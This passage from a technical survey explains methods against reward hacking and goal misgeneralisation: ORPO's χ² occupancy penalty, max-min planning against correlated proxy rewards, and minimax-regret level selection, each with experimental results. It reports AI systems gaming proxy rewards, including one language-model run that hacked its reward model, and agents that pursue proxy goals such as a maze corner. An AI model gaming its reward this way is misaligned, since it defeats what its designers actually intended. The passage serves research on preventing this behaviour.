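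Their construction for ρ = 0.5 shows how the bound can fail. It is a one-step problem with three outcomes, each of which has probability 1/3 under the reference policy:

| Outcome | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| First context, good action | 1 | 1 |
| First context, bad action | 0 | −1 |
| Second context, no choice | −1 | 0 |

Always choosing the good action raises the true return by 0.82 standard deviations, but the bound is −0.60. The proxy ranks the two actions correctly, but its correlation with the true reward is low, mainly because it undervalues the second context, which no policy can influence. Subtracting each context's average from both rewards removes this error, as with ratings in the last section. The correlation then becomes 1 and the bound rises to 0.82, which equals the actual increase.

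### Penalties on actions

The KL penalty commonly used to train language models compares the two policies' actions in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing their occupancies instead, and using χ² divergence rather than KL.

Comparing two policies' actions can miss large differences in behaviour because small changes accumulate over time. Suppose an agent nearly always starts in a good state and leaves it permanently with probability 1% per step. With γ = 0.99, it spends half of its discounted time there. If the probability of leaving rises to 2%, that share falls to a third, but the KL divergence between the policies' actions in the good state is only 0.004. Laidlaw and colleagues use a problem of this kind to prove that, for almost any penalty on differences in actions and any correlation below 1, there is an MDP in which some policy improves the penalised proxy return while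 lowering the true return.

χ² also reacts much more strongly than KL to rare states. The KL penalty for visiting a state more often grows with the logarithm of the ratio f/f₀, whereas the χ² penalty grows with the ratio itself. Suppose the reference policy spends a millionth of its time in some state and the new policy spends a thousandth. The KL divergence between the occupancies is about 0.006. But a true reward with a correlation of 0.8 to the proxy could give that state a value 600 standard deviations below average, which would cost the new policy 0.6. The χ² divergence is about 1, large enough to account for this loss.

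The choice between actions and occupancies makes no difference for a language model that writes a single response to each prompt, because the two divergences are equal in a one-step problem. If each word or word fragment counts as a separate action, the KL divergences are still essentially equal, since only one sequence of actions leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two divergences to differ once developers train language models over conversations with several turns or with tools.

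### Experiments with a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on the four simulated tasks later used for PBRR and on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. For the language model, a small reward model was the proxy and a much larger one stood in for the true reward. In all five settings, the proxy and the true reward were correlated under the reference policy, but optimising the proxy alone reduced the true return to well below that of the reference policy.

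Their method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), can't compute occupancies directly in large problems. It trains a classifier to tell the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's, and uses the classifier's output to estimate the ratio f/f₀. These are median true returns over five random seeds, with the best penalty strength for each method:

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL on actions | χ² on occupancies | Trained on true reward |
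|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Penalising occupancies beat penalising actions on all four simulated tasks. χ² beat KL less consistently, and on the pandemic task a KL penalty on occupancies did best, at −10.24. For the language model, the two medians were close, but χ² was more reliable. When another language model compared the trained model's responses with the reference's, the five χ² runs had win rates between 52% and 54%. The KL runs ranged from 12% to 54%, because one of them had hacked the proxy.

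A policy can outperform the reference policy and still have large regret. The χ² penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward on the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 16% on the pandemic task.

The table also overstates how well every method would do in practice, because the researchers picked each penalty strength by looking at the true return, which a designer couldn't do. The strength made a large difference on the traffic task, where the occupancy χ² penalty gave a median return of about −1,150 at one setting and −54,000 at a quarter of that setting. Even a strong penalty did not always prevent harm. On the insulin task, the researchers tried a strength equal to σ̂, which is more than the bound requires for any positive correlation. An exact planner would have done at least as well as the reference policy, but the median return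 was −113,000, compared with −73,000 for the reference. Approximations in training can therefore break the guarantee.

### Planning against the worst correlated reward

ORPO optimises a single proxy minus a penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead maximises the worst-case return over all rewards that have correlation ρ with the proxy and a fixed mean and standard deviation under the reference policy. The choice of mean and standard deviation only shifts and rescales the worst-case return, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

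Liu and colleagues find the worst reward in this set with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter way to get the same answer. Let w = f/f₀ − 1, the relative change in how often the new policy visits each pair. Under the reference policy, w² averages χ², wẑ averages x, and wz averages the true improvement. We split w and z into a part that follows the proxy and a part that is uncorrelated with it:

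- w = xẑ + v, where v² averages χ² − x².
- z = ρẑ + √(1−ρ²)u, where u has variance 1.

The true improvement is therefore ρx plus √(1−ρ²) times the average of uv. The adversary can choose u freely, and the worst choice points exactly opposite to v. This gives

true improvement ≥ ρx − √(1−ρ²) × √(χ² − x²).

In words, the worst reward penalises the new policy for every change in behaviour that the proxy doesn't explain. With ρ = 0.8 and a proxy gain of x = 1, the two bounds compare as follows, in standard deviations of the true reward:

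| χ² | ORPO's bound | Max-min bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 5 | −0.43 | −0.40 |

At χ² = 2, the max-min calculation gives 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × √(2 − 1) = 0.2, which guarantees a small improvement. At χ² = 5, it gives 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × √(5 − 1) = −0.4. The same proxy gain no longer guarantees an improvement, because achieving it took the policy too far from familiar behaviour.

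The max-min bound is never lower than the older bound, because it is the exact minimum over the set. However, both bounds are positive under the same condition, x > √((1−ρ²)χ²), which here means a χ² below about 2.8. The newer method can therefore guarantee a larger improvement, and may choose a different policy, but it can't show that a policy is safe when the older bound can't.

Both bounds also depend on knowing ρ. If x is positive, a planner can safely underestimate ρ, because the max-min bound rises with it, but overestimating it is dangerous. If the actual correlation in the second row is 0.6, the guarantee falls from 0.2 to 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Liu and colleagues had no principled way to estimate ρ, so they tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. Because they are settings of the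 algorithm rather than measurements, the resulting worst-case returns aren't guarantees about the true reward.

In tests on the same five settings, the max-min policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO's and similar true returns. The new method optimises worst-case return, so some of that advantage is built in. A more independent test used 1,000 rewards drawn at each of several correlation levels for the traffic and pandemic tasks. The max-min policy had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels, although each policy was trained with a single value of ρ.

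Liu and colleagues also found that ORPO's classifier received too little training to estimate f/f₀ accurately, and the resulting policies sometimes visited state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits, where neither bound applies. Training the classifier for longer reduced these visits and improved ORPO's worst-case returns. They found no such visits on the pandemic and insulin tasks, but warn that the classifier may have missed them.

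Worst-case planning over such a broad set of rewards can be too cautious, because many of them are implausible. A second version of the method considers only rewards that are non-negative weighted sums of known features. The worst-case weights then show the designer which features a policy is most likely to exploit. This version did best against the worst reward built from the proxy's own features. It lost some of its advantage when the evaluation included features missing in training, while the general version was barely affected.

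### Penalties as protection against perturbed rewards

The link between a penalty and a set of possible rewards is quite general. Suppose the true reward is r̂ − e, where the error e could be anything in a set E. A policy's worst-case return is then

r̂·f − max over e in E of e·f.

The second term is a penalty that depends only on the policy, so planning for the worst reward in the set is the same as optimising the proxy minus that penalty. The shape of the set determines the penalty. If each entry can be wrong by up to δ independently, every policy has the same penalty and the planner optimises the proxy alone, as in the earlier comparison with maximin. If the errors have mean zero and root-mean-square at most τ under the reference policy, the penalty is τ√χ².

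ORPO's objective is the second case, with τ = σ̂√(1−ρ²). The set in that case contains a rescaled copy of every reward with correlation ρ. It also contains other rewards, so ORPO's bound is lower than the max-min bound.

Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Derman, Geist and Mannor that any MDP with a commonly used entropy or squared-norm penalty on the policy is equivalent to planning against some set of uncertain rewards. So a designer who adds such a penalty to stabilise training also gets protection against certain reward errors, though not necessarily the ones that matter. That theory concerns rectangular uncertainty, so it doesn't directly apply to correlated proxies, where a fixed correlation links the errors in different states.

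### Improvement without a bound on regret

Both the ORPO and the max-min bounds compare the new policy with the reference policy. Like bounds for imitating an expert, they limit regret only if the planner can also bound the reference policy's regret. Laidlaw and colleagues state as a corollary that if the reference policy's regret is at most ε standard deviations of the true reward, the new policy's regret is at most ε minus the guaranteed improvement. For example, a guaranteed improvement of 0.2 reduces a regret bound of 0.5 to 0.3.

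The two aims can also conflict. An optimal policy may depend on states that the reference policy rarely or never visits, and the penalty steers the planner away from those states. More computation won't help, because the planner has no information about the true reward there and would need new feedback on unfamiliar behaviour.

### When the true reward is available but rarely differs from the proxy

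In some problems the true reward is available throughout training, but the agent may still learn to pursue something else. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) describes a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always runs to the corner earns almost as much reward as one that looks for cheese. The difference matters only later, in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. This failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a *proxy goal*.

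A *level* is one variant of the task, such as a particular maze. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal loses more than C of the true return there. In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. A share α of the training levels are distinguishing, and after training the share rises to β. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can see which level it is in.

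The first theorem concerns the usual objective of maximising average return over the training levels. If training finds a policy within ε of the best average, and α is at most ε, that policy may pursue the proxy goal everywhere and lose more than βC on average after training. The proxy-seeking policy is optimal in every non-distinguishing level and loses at most 1 in each of the others, so its average training loss is at most α. For example, if one training maze in 1,000 has the cheese away from the corner, a policy that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not that training is likely to produce it.

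The second theorem concerns minimax regret, where an adversary picks the levels. Because the agent can see the level, the minimax regret is zero, just as it is for a planner who learns the reward before choosing a policy. A policy within ε of the minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in every level and under any mixture of levels it meets later. If the agent can't see everything relevant about the level, the bound has to include the smallest maximum regret any policy can achieve.

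The two theorems use the same ε, but a maximum regret of ε is much harder to achieve than an average regret of ε. A policy with an average training regret of ε has an average regret of at most ε/α in the distinguishing levels. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 if a tenth of the levels are distinguishing, but if only one in 1,000 is, the bound is 10, which is uninformative. Ordinary training can therefore also produce the right goal if its average regret is small enough compared with α.

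Maximin would be a poor substitute for minimax regret here. An adversary that minimises the agent's return can choose mazes where the cheese is out of reach, and the agent learns nothing from them because every policy gets zero return. These mazes have zero regret, so a regret-maximising adversary has no reason to pick them.

### Choosing levels with high regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three training methods:

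- *Domain randomisation* draws levels at random from the training distribution.
- *Robust prioritised level replay* (PLR⊥) also draws levels at random, but it estimates the agent's regret on each one, keeps those with the highest estimates in a buffer and trains the agent only on levels from the buffer.
- *ACCEL* does the same and also makes small random edits to levels in the buffer, keeping the edited versions if their estimated regret is high.

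The experiments used three grid worlds. In the first, the proxy goal is the corner. In the second, it is a dish that usually holds the cheese. In the third, a mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training levels in this third world have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting keys it doesn't need.

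With domain randomisation, the agent pursued the proxy goal unless distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the training levels in the corner and key tasks, or about 1% in the dish task. The regret-based methods usually needed fewer. In the corner task, all of them learned the true goal with 1% distinguishing levels, and some with less. The adversary generally picked distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the training distribution, as the theory predicts.

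The best results came from combining ACCEL with an exact calculation of each level's highest possible return. This combination learned the true goal in all three tasks at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. At a share of zero, the adversary had no distinguishing levels to find, because the edits in the main experiments never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In a separate test with edits that could, ACCEL learned the true goal even from a share of zero.

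### When regret estimates are wrong

The highest possible return can rarely be calculated exactly outside simple grid worlds. A more practical estimate of regret takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level and subtracts its current average return there. This estimate is too low when the agent has never done well in that level. For example, if the best possible return is 1 but the agent has never earned more than 0.2 and still earns 0.2, the estimated regret is 0 although the true regret is 0.8. The adversary then discards a level on which the agent still needs training.

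This happened in the key task. Distinguishing levels have few chests, so the agent seldom earned a high return in them by chance, and the estimates made them look unimportant. With these estimates, ACCEL did worse than both domain randomisation and PLR⊥. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's greater freedom to search for levels became a disadvantage because it let ACCEL follow the biased estimates further. They propose training a second policy to estimate the highest achievable return, or using the predictions of a learned value function.

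Better estimates still wouldn't help if the reward itself were wrong in the rare levels. The theorems and experiments assume that the training reward matches the true goal there too. But designers tend to write rewards with common situations in mind, so a hand-written reward is most likely to be wrong in unusual levels. An adversary that maximises regret under a mistaken reward would concentrate training on the levels where that reward is wrong.
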